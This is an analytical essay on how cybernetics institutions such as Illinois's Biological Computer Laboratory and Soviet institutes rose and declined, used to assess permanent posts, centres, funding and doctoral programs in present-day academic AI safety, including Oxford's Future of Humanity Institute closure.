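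At least five Western journals had some form of the word "cybernetics" in their titles. *Kybernetik* and *Cybernetica* appeared in continental Europe. The United States had the *Journal of Cybernetics* and the transactions on cybernetics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to Elstob, George helped found *Kybernetes* in Britain and supported it for over 25 years, so it must have begun by about 1972. Anyone using these journals as markers would also want to know when the others began, how much they published and how many of their articles dealt with cybernetics in Wiener's sense. No published census seems to cover these points.

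The societies are a little easier to date. *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*, a further review of Kline's book from the British Society for Literature and Science, mentions that the American Society for Cybernetics began with covert CIA support. This was at about the time the agency's analysts were counting Soviet institutes. Britain's Cybernetics Society held its fifth annual conference at Brunel in September 1978, according to the program in its *CybCon '78* (2003), so the first was in 1974 if it never skipped a year. Brunel's syllabus also mentions an International Association of Cybernetics and a Medical Cybernetics Society, but doesn't give their size or founding dates.

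### The Soviet program on paper

The Soviet numbers are much larger. The CIA reported that new institutes in six cities "approximately doubled the number of such institutes" in 1965, which implies an increase from about six to about twelve. At least four new serials began. The Cybernetics Council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which coordinated the research, met every two weeks and helped organize at least six major conferences, including one in Tbilisi with about 130 papers.

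In September 1965 the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences completed plans for a "cybernetics center" around its institute in Kiev, with a computing centre, an experimental factory and housing for 6,000 people. It would also train specialists in cybernetics for industry, economics and medicine. These plans are good evidence of the state's ambition in 1965, but not of actual posts or buildings.

Some of the growth also depended on Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Kiev institute, sat on the Cybernetics Council and was a vice-president of the Ukrainian academy. He also edited two of the four new serials, *Kibernetika* and *Problems of Theoretical Cybernetics*. The other two covered automated measurement and mathematical economics and did not have cybernetics in their titles.

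### How much of the Soviet program was cybernetics?

The CIA's descriptions of the six new institutes show why one should be careful with the total:

| City | What opened in 1965 |
|---|---|
| Tashkent | An Institute of Cybernetics, the first in Soviet Central Asia, mainly for economic planning and the management of industry |
| Minsk | An Institute of Technical Cybernetics |
| Gorky | An Institute of Applied Mathematics and Cybernetics at the state university |
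| Yerevan | An Institute of Cybernetics made by reorganizing a computer centre |
| Baku | An Institute of Cybernetics made by reorganizing a computer centre |
| Leningrad | An Institute for Complex Social Research |

The institutes in Yerevan and Baku took over existing organizations, so they added less capacity than new institutes would have. The one in Leningrad combined mathematics with conventional sociology to study subjects such as economic control and the physiology of work. Without these three, the total would have risen by about half, from about six to nine. Even nine may be too many, because the CIA's summary doesn't show whether any of the older institutes had also begun as something else.

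However, an institute can take on new work along with a new name. The Academy of Sciences told the Baku institute to study the theory of automata (abstract models of computing machines) as well as the management of the local oil industry, and planned to give it 14 laboratories. If a computer centre's staff stopped running calculations for others and began doing their own research, the field gained from the change. Leaving out Yerevan and Baku is therefore probably too strict, and the fairest estimate is between nine and eleven.

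The conference count has a smaller error. The Council helped to hold five of the six conferences in 1965. The other, on planning experiments, took place in December 1964, but the Soviet press did not report it until July 1965.

A larger problem is how broadly Soviet officials defined cybernetics. Their subject index for the literature had more than 80 main headings. Some, such as pattern recognition and the modelling of thought, would have suited the Macy conferences. Others included queueing theory, relay circuits, linear programming, mathematical statistics and computers, which a Western university would have divided among its departments of mathematics, electrical engineering, economics and, a little later, computer science. The CIA's analysts concluded that the range was so wide that attempting a complete review would be futile.

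American engineers, by contrast, largely avoided the word "cybernetics" after the 1950s, Stephan writes, even when they were working on feedback control or information theory. The same paper on control theory might therefore count as cybernetics in Moscow and as electrical engineering in Boston. A comparison based on names exaggerates the Soviet lead because it includes too much Soviet work and too little American work.

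Including computers inflated the count even more. The CIA reported that the number of Soviet computer centres rose from 240 to 350 in 1965, but according to a footnote, the extra 110 were centres "built or identified" that year, so some may have been running for years before the CIA identified them. Most were also only possible members of a planned national information network, which the CIA judged to be at an early stage. The same survey of cybernetics covered Poland's plan for 1966 to 1970, which largely dealt with distributing computers, with 57 going to city computing centres and 48 to educational institutions.

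After the Party endorsed cybernetics in 1961, Soviet scientists had a good reason to use the label generously, because a director who described his work that way could hope for more support. The CIA may also have had a reason to accept large numbers, since a threatening rival program made its report more important. But its analysts also reported that American visitors to the Black Sea conference thought most Soviet work on controlling industry by computer was still being planned or in limited use.

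The cybernetics label produced some lasting organizations, although not always for cybernetics. In a history of the Soviet Cybernetics Council, *Научный совет по комплексной проблеме «Кибернетика» при Президиуме АН СССР*, Zimirev (2023) finds that the council fought for laboratories, equipment and training in promising fields such as engineering psychology and machine learning. It also helped bring statistics and computers into biology, linguistics and economics. A Soviet linguist who got a computer this way benefited from cybernetics but might have had no interest in sustaining the field.

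### The counts by region

The table below combines these figures. A gap means there is no reliable count, not a count of zero. The largest gaps are in the numbers of departments and degrees in continental Western Europe, permanent professors anywhere, and doctorates awarded in cybernetics. Without the last two, we can't calculate whether the field was training enough successors to replace its professors, even in the years when it had the most programs.

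| Marker | Region | Figure | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | United States | Gap | | |
| Departments | Britain | At least 2: Reading and Brunel | Reading by 1967; Brunel from about 1970 to the early 1980s | University of Reading; Elstob |
| Departments | Continental Western Europe | Gap: some existed, but there is no total | | Müller |
| Degree programs | United States | At least 2: UCLA (bachelor's) and San Jose State (master's) | UCLA 1972 to 2006 under that name; San Jose State by 1970, closing date a gap | Chou; UCLA; Online Archive of California |
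| Degree programs | Britain | At least 2: Reading (bachelor's) and Brunel (postgraduate) | Reading's opening date a gap, closed to new students from 2016; Brunel from 1968, closing date a gap | University of Reading; Elstob |
| Degree programs | Continental Western Europe | Gap | | |
| Laboratories | United States | Biological Computer Laboratory; total a gap | Opened 1958 | Müller |
| Institutes | Soviet Union | About 12 as reported; 9 to 11 after allowing for relabeling | End of 1965 | Calculated from CIA |
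| Journals | United States | At least 2: *Journal of Cybernetics* and the IEEE transactions | Gap | |
| Journals | Britain | At least 1: *Kybernetes* | By about 1972 | Elstob |
| Journals | Continental Western Europe | At least 2: *Kybernetik* and *Cybernetica* | Gap | |
| Journals | East Germany | At least 1, on information processing and cybernetics | 1965 | CIA |
| Journals | Soviet Union | At least 5, including 4 new serials | 1963 to 1965 | CIA |
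| Societies | United States | American Society for Cybernetics | Founded 1964 | Stephan |
| Societies | Britain | Cybernetics Society | Active by 1978 | Cybernetics Society |
| Societies | Continental Western Europe | Gap | | |
| Coordinating bodies | Soviet Union | Cybernetics Council, a state body | Meeting every two weeks in 1965 | CIA |
| Major conferences | Soviet Union | At least 6, of which 5 took place in 1965 | December 1964 to November 1965 | CIA |

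## What happened to cybernetics' institutions when founders and funders left?

The leading American cybernetics laboratory closed a few years after its military funders withdrew. The American Society for Cybernetics outlived its early crises but shrank to about 100 members. In the Soviet Union, where the state paid for the institutes directly, at least one survived by giving up the project it was created for.

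### A laboratory with one main funder

Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) opened on 1 January 1958 as part of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Its researchers studied how nerves and sense organs process information and built circuits that imitated them. One machine, the Numarete, had a 12-by-12 grid of light sensors and displayed the number of objects placed on it.

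*A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists 25 sponsored projects between 1958 and 1974. The Air Force paid for 15 of them, and the Navy and the Army for one each. Civilian government agencies paid for six and private foundations for two. The list gives no amounts, but Müller considers the Air Force and the Navy the main supporters. His later essay, *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, adds that the university covered only a fraction of the costs and that even a secretary's wages had to come from research money.

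BCL depended on its founder almost as heavily. Von Foerster led or co-led 20 of the 25 projects. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who worked there as a guest, could not remember anything one would call a "BCL meeting". Von Foerster talked to and understood every group, but the groups did not always understand each other. A new director would have had to take over those conversations as well as the grants.

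BCL survived the early loss of its Navy funding because the Air Force was still paying. Asaro writes in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* that the Navy suddenly withdrew its money in 1963, which ended plans for a Numarete with up to 160,000 sensors. Müller lists the Navy contract as ending in 1961.

For its first decade BCL did almost no teaching. Students earned wages on research projects, but there was no curriculum in cybernetics, so the university had no courses to keep running if the laboratory closed. This began to change in 1968, when a group of students asked for a course on how people and machines solve problems. *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, Hutchinson's history of the laboratory, reports that seventy students enrolled.

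Teaching might have given the university its own reason to keep BCL, but the course caused controversy first. The students' final project was an irreverent guide to the university, and parents' groups complained about obscenity and drugs. Von Foerster had to defend it at a hearing.

### How the money ran out

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research money to projects with a direct military purpose. Umpleby describes it as an attempt to calm campus protests against the Vietnam War. It had a perverse effect on BCL, which lost its military funding because it had never produced anything the military could use.

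Müller came to think that the law was only part of the explanation. At about the same time, the Air Force closed the office that had paid for much of this research and removed its two key officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson. They had promised Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher at the University of Georgia with three employees, that his contract would continue with more money. On 6 January 1970 he learned by telegram that the money had stopped in December.

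BCL's main funder was a branch of the American military, but the funding depended a good deal on two civil servants who liked this kind of work. Funding can therefore be more concentrated than a list of sponsors suggests, even when the sponsor is a government.

The dates in Müller's list show how quickly the support disappeared:

| 1 January | Sponsored projects under way at BCL |
|---|---|
| 1968 | 6 |
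| 1969 | 6 |
| 1970 | 3 |
| 1971 | 1 |
| 1972 | 1 |
| 1973 | 0 |
| 1974 | 1 |

The Air Force still began one more two-year grant in October 1970, after the amendment had passed. When that grant ended in September 1972, BCL had no sponsored project for eleven months.

According to von Foerster's letters, in July 1970 he was travelling to Washington almost every second week to look for money, and was trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs before the next year. By August 1972 the laboratory had one employee, and he was paying her himself.

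He also tried civilian funders. The National Science Foundation had asked for basic research on "national needs", and BCL proposed a computer system that would let citizens work on social problems in ordinary language, but the foundation declined. Reviewers of the laboratory's proposals from these years judged them by the standards of their own disciplines. One wanted a different programming language, and another, probably a social scientist, doubted that a project about cognition would be socially useful. A third found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The reviewers may have been right about the projects, since no computer in 1972 could converse in ordinary language. But if the field had had its own referees and budget, people who shared its aims would have judged its work.

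In May 1973 von Foerster had one government office left that had not refused him funding, and an official there told him that it did not intend to fund him either. A small foundation called POINT then supported BCL's final project, a student-produced anthology of cybernetics. Von Foerster could see no way to pay for the laboratory, and in June 1974 he asked to retire.

No successor was available, and the laboratory stored its papers and offered its instruments to others. *Ingenious* (UIAA, 2020), an article from the university's alumni association, dates the closure to 1975, but Müller writes that the winding up took two years, until the last doctoral students had gone.

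### What tenure saved, and what it didn't

Von Foerster kept his professorship throughout the crisis, but the post belonged to electrical engineering rather than to cybernetics. The university would apparently have let him go on teaching introductory courses, which he told his wife he did not want to do at his age. Tenure protected his salary but could not pay for assistants, equipment or students.

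The philosopher Gotthard Günther was less secure. Müller counts his professorship as one of two permanent ones at BCL, along with the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's, so a count of permanent posts there in 1969 would have included his. But Air Force grants had paid for Günther's research, and when they ran out in 1970, the year he turned 70, he increasingly taught in Hamburg instead.

Umpleby says that American cybernetics programs mostly ended with their founders. He took his doctorate at Illinois in 1975 and knew many of the people involved, but his claim is hard to check because he gives no list of programs or closing dates. UCLA's renamed major is a partial exception, perhaps because several departments shared the teaching.

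The order of events at BCL does not fit Umpleby's pattern. The laboratory lost its funding, von Foerster retired as a result, and the laboratory then closed. If other programs ended the same way, the founder's retirement would be a poor explanation of their closure, and a succession plan would not have saved them.

### The American Society for Cybernetics

The American Society for Cybernetics grew out of a Washington lunch club whose members came from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and other organizations. Umpleby attributes its founding in 1964 more to fear of a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union than to the Macy conferences. A National Science Foundation grant helped it start the *Journal of Cybernetics*, and it held its first conference in 1967.

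The society lost its journal in the early 1970s and went for years without meetings. Its officers in Washington also quarrelled, and for a few years there was a rival American Cybernetics Association in Philadelphia. When the two reunited, they kept the older society's name and the newer one's by-laws. The society began holding conferences again in the early 1980s and renewed its links with its former journal, by then called *Cybernetics and Systems*. But the society usually had fewer than 400 members.

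In 1987 the society's members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system being studied. Von Foerster had introduced the term at the society's 1974 meeting. Membership then fell to about 100. Engineers who wanted to design better control systems no longer had much reason to join.

The society could survive these losses because its members earned their living elsewhere. But this also meant it had no jobs to offer the next generation, so its survival did little for the field's durability. In *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond*, a page on the society's website, Whitaker (2003) asked whether cybernetics had been "cursed by success". Whitaker insisted that the field was still active and that its better-known descendants had hidden this.

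### How a Soviet institute could keep going and change its purpose

Soviet cybernetics had more official support than the American field did. *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (Gerovitch, 2002) describes it as a movement to reform science and society with mathematics and computers. Under Stalin, officials had suppressed genetics and several other subjects, and in the late 1950s scientists revived some of them under new names. Genetics became "biological cybernetics", and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics". Gerovitch concludes that by the end of the 1960s cybernetics had become a "shallow fashionable trend".

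*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Gerovitch, Baltic Worlds, 2009) shows how this happened at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which the government created in 1963 to plan a national computer network for managing the economy. The institute had no computer until 1967, when it got a slow, unreliable machine that it had to keep in a local high school. Its own building was not ready until the mid-1970s.

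The plan also threatened the officials whose decisions the network would have taken over. They could block it without rejecting it, by ordering reviews and revisions until nothing was left. The Ministry of Defense was building its own network and refused to share it. So the institute dropped the national system from its research agenda and instead developed mathematical models of an ideal economy, which Gerovitch calls "optimization on paper".

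This kept the organization alive. Economists could publish papers on ideal plans without taking power from any ministry, and the work still counted as economic cybernetics. The official definition of the field was so broad that a director could change the research almost completely and keep the label. Other scientists came to need the label less. Geneticists, for example, could call their subject genetics once the government stopped persecuting them in the mid-1960s.

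Several institutes outlasted the Soviet Union. The one in Kiev survived the death of its founding director, Viktor Glushkov, in 1982 and is now named after him. The Institute of Technical Cybernetics in Minsk became part of an informatics institute in 2002. But anyone who counted the surviving institutes would greatly overestimate how much of the original program survived. The same could happen in AI safety if a government institute kept its staff and budget but stopped testing for the dangers that worried its founders.

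### Why did the field decline?

Some scholars emphasize weak institutions. Schramm observes in *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, a 2005 literature review in German, that cyberneticians failed to secure their own professorships and departments even though the field had a shared core of ideas. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argues in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that some of the best-known British cyberneticians worked on the subject outside their regular jobs and met in informal groups, which left them with no dependable way of training successors.

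Umpleby doubts that there was a shared core. He cites Eric Dent, who found in a 1996 dissertation that the systems sciences had each broken with classical science in a different way. Some emphasized self-organization, for example, and others the role of the observer. Each group then developed its own language and methods, and questions that were urgent for one group hardly came up in another.

Others think cybernetics lost its people and money to more useful fields. Kline's history follows its ideas into computing and engineering. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, writes that the field "slowly dissolved" in the 1970s. His essay on BCL gives a practical reason. A laboratory that wanted to extend work on the Numarete had to spend months building its own machine, and two hand-built machines might behave differently. A computer simulation could be copied onto tape and run elsewhere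 with little change. By the mid to late 1960s, simulations dominated the conferences where BCL had once shown its machines.

Political suspicion of cybernetics may also have contributed to BCL's decline, but it can't be the main reason, because the Air Force kept funding BCL throughout the 1960s, when fear of Soviet cybernetics was at its height. Gerovitch argues that Wiener's pacifism and the Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics made American officials suspicious of the field. Von Foerster agreed, recalling that "they wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

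### Which explanation fits best?

A field could survive losing military money. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began paying generously for artificial intelligence research at MIT, where Marvin Minsky later recalled that for a few years he never had to choose between projects. The Mansfield Amendment applied to that money too, and artificial intelligence survived. An even closer comparison is the University of Illinois's Digital Computer Laboratory, which built some of the first large university computers. It became the Department of Computer Science in 1964, and the department still exists.

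Both examples support the view that institutions matter, since computer science had degrees, departments and students when money became scarce. But computer science also had results that industry and government wanted, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Universities may have created the departments because the work was useful, in which case the departments were not an independent cause of the field's survival.

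The evidence that disagreement was the main cause is weaker. The American Society for Cybernetics lost most of its members when it finally settled on one interpretation of its subject, and cognitive science has lasted without settling on one. Disagreement could still have done damage earlier by making it hard to tell a dean what a cybernetics department would teach.

A better test would follow individual careers. BCL's publication list has just over a hundred authors, and someone could find out where each of them worked in 1965, 1975 and 1985, and on what. Each explanation predicts something different:

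- If weak institutions were decisive, people with secure posts should have continued in cybernetics, while those on grants left when the money stopped in the early 1970s.
- If other fields drew people away, many researchers should have moved before 1970, including some with secure posts.
- If disagreement was decisive, even those who stayed in secure posts should have split into groups that rarely cited each other.

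Without such a study, the most reasonable view is that BCL closed so quickly because of weak institutions and that nobody replaced it because of competition from computing. BCL had six projects under way at the start of 1969, so it was not declining for lack of support. But the conferences had already turned to digital simulation, and a university with money for a new laboratory in 1976 would probably have spent it on computer science.

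### Survivors in engineering

The largest surviving institution is probably the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Umpleby traces it to Wiener's branch of cybernetics, which became part of electrical engineering, and says it is mainly concerned with systems engineering. The society still holds an annual conference and publishes *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*.

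It avoids most of the problems that BCL had. Its officers are elected for limited terms, so it doesn't depend on any founder staying. Members pay dues and libraries buy its journals, while engineering departments and companies pay the researchers' salaries. Those departments also train new researchers, whether or not the students are called cyberneticians.

A Norwegian department has lasted in much the same way. Jens Balchen founded what is now the Department of Engineering Cybernetics in Trondheim in 1954, and it has outlived him. It teaches control engineering and robotics, and Norwegian industry hires its graduates.

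Both survivors found people who would pay for control systems, and neither has much to do with the questions about minds and societies that brought Mead, Bateson and McCulloch to the Macy conferences. Work on those questions had no comparable customers, and the people who kept asking them ended up in a society of about 100 members.

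## How many university posts and doctoral programs does AI safety have?

Universities have advertised only a handful of permanent posts in AI safety. Most professors who work on it hold posts in computer science or another established subject, and many of the other researchers have contracts of one to three years. There seems to be no census of any of these groups, so the counts here combine two public directories with job advertisements and university web pages. British universities share a job board, which makes their posts easier to find than American ones.

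### Two permanent posts, or perhaps five

At least two permanent posts have had "AI safety" in their titles. Both were lectureships, roughly the British equivalent of assistant professorships, at the University of York in England.

The University of York advertised a post in 2025 as *Lecturer in AI Safety*. The successful applicant would spend three years as a research fellow, paid by a gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation, and then become a lecturer in 2028. This resembles what the Whitaker Foundation did for biomedical engineering. It is cheap for the donor, since three years' salary at the advertised pay comes to about £136,000 to £167,000, after which the university could be paying for decades. By comparison, U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI* reports that Google and the University of Toronto put up $20 million for one endowed chair in AI generally.

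The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) advertises a post that is permanent from the start, and it does not mention a gift. This is probably a second post, but if York failed to fill the first and advertised it again, the two advertisements are for the same job.

The number of such posts also depends on the definition of AI safety. York's lecturers join a group that has worked on the safety of complex engineered systems for nearly forty years, with partners such as Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover. In 2025, applicants could propose research on large language models, AI with a physical body, or the combination of safety and security. Someone could hold either post until retirement without studying misalignment or loss of control, so if AI safety covers only those two topics, the lower bound on the number of posts is zero.

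On a looser definition, there are at least five. The University of Manchester's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security (Criminology)* (2026) is permanent and is part of a £4.73 million investment by the university. The University of Bath's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was open to any kind of AI research, with AI security among three preferred areas. The University of Georgia advertised a tenure-track post with an emphasis on AI security. None of the three universities asked for research on the problems that most worry AI safety's founders, though someone who does that research could have applied.

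American departments often advertise for machine learning in general and hire the best candidate, who may be a safety researcher. A count of job titles that mention safety will leave her out, but the directories might include her.

### Professors who turned to AI safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from advanced AI, listed 63 faculty members in its *AI Existential Safety Community* in September 2026. Professors apply to join the list. 80,000 Hours' directory for prospective doctoral students, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, had 58 names in November 2025. The two lists include 102 people in total, with 19 on both. A few of the 102 work outside universities.

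The overlap gives a rough idea of how many people both lists missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them and later checking how many in a new catch carry a mark. Here the first list "marked" 63 people, and 19 of the 58 on the second list, about a third, are marked. If the first list therefore contains about a third of everyone, the total is

63 × 58 / 19 ≈ 192.

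The method assumes that being on one list makes a professor no more likely to be on the other, which is surely false. Well-known people tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. But the lists also have different standards, and if many people on one would never qualify for the other, the estimate is too high. The true number is plausibly in the low hundreds, but the estimate is not reliable to the third digit.

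Some of the people listed have only a loose connection to the subject. The supervisors' directory includes David Blei, a statistician, and Chelsea Finn, who is best known for teaching robots to learn. Professors also have a financial reason to join the other list, because the Future of Life Institute offers members funding for graduate students and postdocs who work on existential safety. Both lists are slow to change, and still show David Krueger at Cambridge although he moved to Montreal in 2024.

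Twenty-six of the 63 are listed as full or associate professors and 28 as assistant professors, most of whom would still have to earn tenure. The remaining nine include three with research titles, whose pay may come from grants, and one visiting professor. So even if every entry were current, fewer than half would clearly have permanent posts.

Almost none of these posts is reserved for AI safety. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is a physicist at MIT, and when he retires his department will presumably want another physicist. Three faculty members direct the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to Stanford University's *Our People*. Two are in aeronautics and astronautics, and the third is a research professor of computer science. If they left, Stanford could fill all three posts with excellent engineers who didn't want to run the centre.

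Such a professor can stop or reduce her university work long before she retires. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto have both worked at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan of Berkeley has led safety work at Google DeepMind. All three are still on the Future of Life Institute's list. They remain in the field, but a professor on leave at a company teaches fewer courses and takes fewer doctoral students. If she resigns, her department can replace her with a specialist in computer vision.

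A tenured professor of machine learning who becomes worried about deceptive models can also start work on them next week, without asking a foundation to create a post. If enough of her colleagues share the worry, they may choose a successor who does too. General posts like hers are probably the field's largest source of secure jobs, even though none are reserved for AI safety.

### Fixed-term posts

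Temporary jobs are easier to find. From late 2025 to August 2026, at least five universities advertised posts of this kind:

- University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) runs until 1 October 2027, and any extension depends on project funding.
- UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) lasts one year.
- King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (technical AI safety)* and Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety* are postdoctoral posts, which are normally temporary.
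- University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* has money for three years "in the first instance".

An American reader would assume that an assistant professor is on the way to tenure, but the Cambridge post is for a fixed term.

There are certainly far more than five posts. A count of advertisements misses posts that are already filled. If posts last two years on average, a university with ten of them will advertise about five a year. One Oxford institute had around 40 staff in 2019, most of them on short contracts.

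| Kind of post | Best count | When | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, advertised for AI safety | 2, or 5 with AI security and trust | Mostly June 2025 to June 2026 | Misses people hired under broader titles and most American posts; may count one job twice |
| Professors in other subjects who work on it | 102 names, perhaps about 190 people | November 2025 and September 2026 | Includes people with a slight interest and people who have moved |
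| Fixed-term research and teaching posts | At least 5 advertised | Late 2025 to August 2026 | Far too low, because it counts openings and not the people already employed |

### Centres at Berkeley and Cambridge

Many temporary researchers work in centres, which universities can set up without creating a department. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy provided about $5.6 million over five years to start it. In 2021 it provided about $11.4 million for another five years, so the second grant was due to end in about 2026. In February 2026, UC Berkeley advertised a one-year post at the centre, which suggests that the centre still hires with short-term money.

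The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *People* page listed Russell at the head of its faculty in 2024. He has a permanent professorship in electrical engineering and computer sciences, as von Foerster had at Illinois, so the university would keep paying him if the centre closed. He has led the centre since it began, so it is unknown whether the university would keep it if he retired.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has changed leaders several times. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, with early money from Tallinn. In 2023 it recruited the historian Matthew Connelly from Columbia University (CSER, 2023). According to the Future of Life Institute's grant record, *University of Cambridge*, the institute's $1 million grant enabled CSER to fund a five-year post for him. By 2026, well before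 the five years were over, S. M. Amadae had replaced him as director (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Professor S. M. Amadae*). The centre has kept going through these changes, which is better evidence of its durability than a succession plan would be.

The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a multi-million-dollar gift from Carl Feinberg to endow a permanent professorship of global risk within CSER. This is probably the most secure professorship in the area, but its holder may not work on AI safety. CSER also studies pandemics, climate change and other dangers, and the terms of the gift would allow the university to appoint an expert on volcanoes.

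A second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice* (2025), for a one-day-a-week post, still named the trust as the centre's funder. Stephen Cave was the centre's first executive director, and by May 2026 Rachel Adams had the job, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*. The ten-year grant is now ending, so it will soon be clearer how much of the centre the university will pay for.

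Both Cambridge centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023. The institute teaches master's and doctoral students, and the duties of CSER's new assistant professor include teaching a master's degree in global risk. Fee-paying students give a university a reason to keep its teachers, and von Foerster's laboratory never managed to give Illinois such a reason.

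### Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, after almost nineteen years, even though its founder had not left and it still had money to spend. Its closure shows that a research centre can depend as much on its host university as on its founder and funders.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, started FHI in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and major donor to Oxford. Sandberg (2024) writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that for the first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. They did some less relevant work for income, such as a European project on the ethics of human enhancement. Later a reinsurance company paid for research on whether insurers relied too heavily on the same models of catastrophe.

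Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) then received much more money. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to about 40 staff, but the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them, so a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

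FHI belonged to that faculty and had outgrown it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history in the magazine *Asterisk*, former assistant director Niel Bowerman says that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's staff complained that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A philanthropist offered money to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, but accepting it was so difficult, partly because the project needed outside software engineers, that the expansion never happened.

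The university had complaints of its own. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. These were small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

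In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Most of the staff were on two- or three-year contracts, so the institute shrank without dismissals. Sandberg defends the short contracts because FHI wanted to take chances on unusual candidates and Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss people. FHI extended perhaps 30% of the contracts. But short contracts also left the researchers with little protection once the faculty no longer wanted them.

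Several attempts to improve matters failed. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university did not appreciate it. In 2021 FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned the same year. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized him for neglecting management and relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

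Then, in January 2023, Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996 and apologized for it, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. According to FHI's staff, the university would discuss the institute's future only with its director, so for seven months it discussed it with nobody. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere.

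The senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university, but none of these happened. Late in 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who had come about his computer.

Oxford and FHI gave largely different public explanations for the closure. The university cited a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research", recognized FHI's contribution, and said it expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty in its closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Bostrom said that the university told him it lacked the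 capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part.

Most of what is publicly known comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined an interview, and *Asterisk* receives money from the foundation that was FHI's main funder. But Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the beginning, accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and badly misjudged how some of its messages would sound. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions under the same faculty in a more conventional academic style, was still open when Ough wrote. So the faculty probably objected more to FHI's way of working than to its subject.

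Von Foerster's laboratory had no money for research, although his university would have kept him. FHI had money but couldn't hire because its university wouldn't allow it. A donor who wants a centre to last should therefore ask who could stop it from spending a grant, as well as who might replace the grant.

Most former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute continued their work at AI companies, in government and at new nonprofits. Few stayed at Oxford, though Toby Ord, one of the institute's senior philosophers, now works on AI governance elsewhere in the university.

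### Doctoral programs, fellowships and courses

At least two doctoral programs, both British, have had safety in their titles. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, pays for "centres for doctoral training", which admit a group of students each year and teach them together. King's College London and Imperial College London opened one in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence in 2019. The University of York opened another, on the safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems, in 2024. Each planned to admit about 60 students over five years, or about 12 a year.

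The government normally funds such a centre for about eight years, so that the last intake can finish. Funding for the first should end in about 2027 and for the second in about 2032. York might admit students as late as 2028, but there is no guarantee of a successor. Eight years is longer than most philanthropic grants last, but much shorter than a professor's career.

Both programs use a broad definition of safety. The London centre focused on methods for checking that an AI system meets a specification, and York's also draws on law and philosophy. Only some of the roughly 120 students will work on the dangers that the narrow definition covers.

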